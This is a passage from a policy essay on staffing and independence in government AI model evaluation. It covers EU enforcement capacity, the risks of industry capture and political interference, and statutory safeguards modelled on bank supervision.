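The EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about as many as METR has, but far fewer than UK AISI.

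METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. One such study a year at each of six companies would take 165 person-weeks, or fewer than four full-time staff working 44 weeks a year. If the law required a study of every major model, and each company released eight a year, the studies would take 1,320 person-weeks, or 30 full-time staff, which is nearly the whole EU unit.

A law could therefore start with an annual study of each company and short tests of each model, then require more as the field grew. Guaranteed demand would also encourage people to train for the work. At present, an evaluator that hires ten specialists may have no work for them if a provider doesn't renew its contract.

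Legislating too quickly could produce many superficial audits. Companies could advertise that they had passed, and the public might be more reassured than the audits justified.

### Capture by industry

Regulators can come to share the views of the companies they oversee, especially when they depend on those companies for information and future jobs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Sacks complained about a different danger, that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. An expensive testing requirement could favor them by burdening smaller competitors, although a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt those competitors.

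In bank supervision, an examiner's own employer can remove her even when the bank she examines cannot. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said it had fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She had also secretly recorded meetings in which some colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman.

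US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they take a job at a bank they supervised, and agencies rotate examiners between banks. An AI regulator could do the same. Letting vetted outside researchers test AI models as well might work better, because a regulator captured by the industry would have to explain why outsiders kept finding problems it had missed.

### Political control of the public body

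A government that controls access can use it for its own ends. It might tell its testers to ignore a favoured company or investigate a critic of the president, or it might keep out an allied country's institute. The secrecy of the American review framework makes such decisions hard to detect. European enforcement is also open to political pressure. For example, senior US officials condemned the Commission's fine on X as an attack on American companies.

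Officials can also interfere with voluntary access, as the White House did when it interrupted UK AISI's testing without any law that required companies to comply. A statute could at least limit what officials may do. It could set a deadline for each evaluation, require written reasons for demanding or refusing access, and let companies and testers challenge those reasons in court. It could also give the head of the testing body a fixed term and require a public summary of every evaluation, with a note of anything withheld for security.

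Even then, legislators could repeal the law or cut the testing body's funding. Researchers with their own right of access would be harder to silence, as long as the same officials didn't control their vetting. Article 40 assigns vetting to national regulators, which EU law requires to act independently of their governments.
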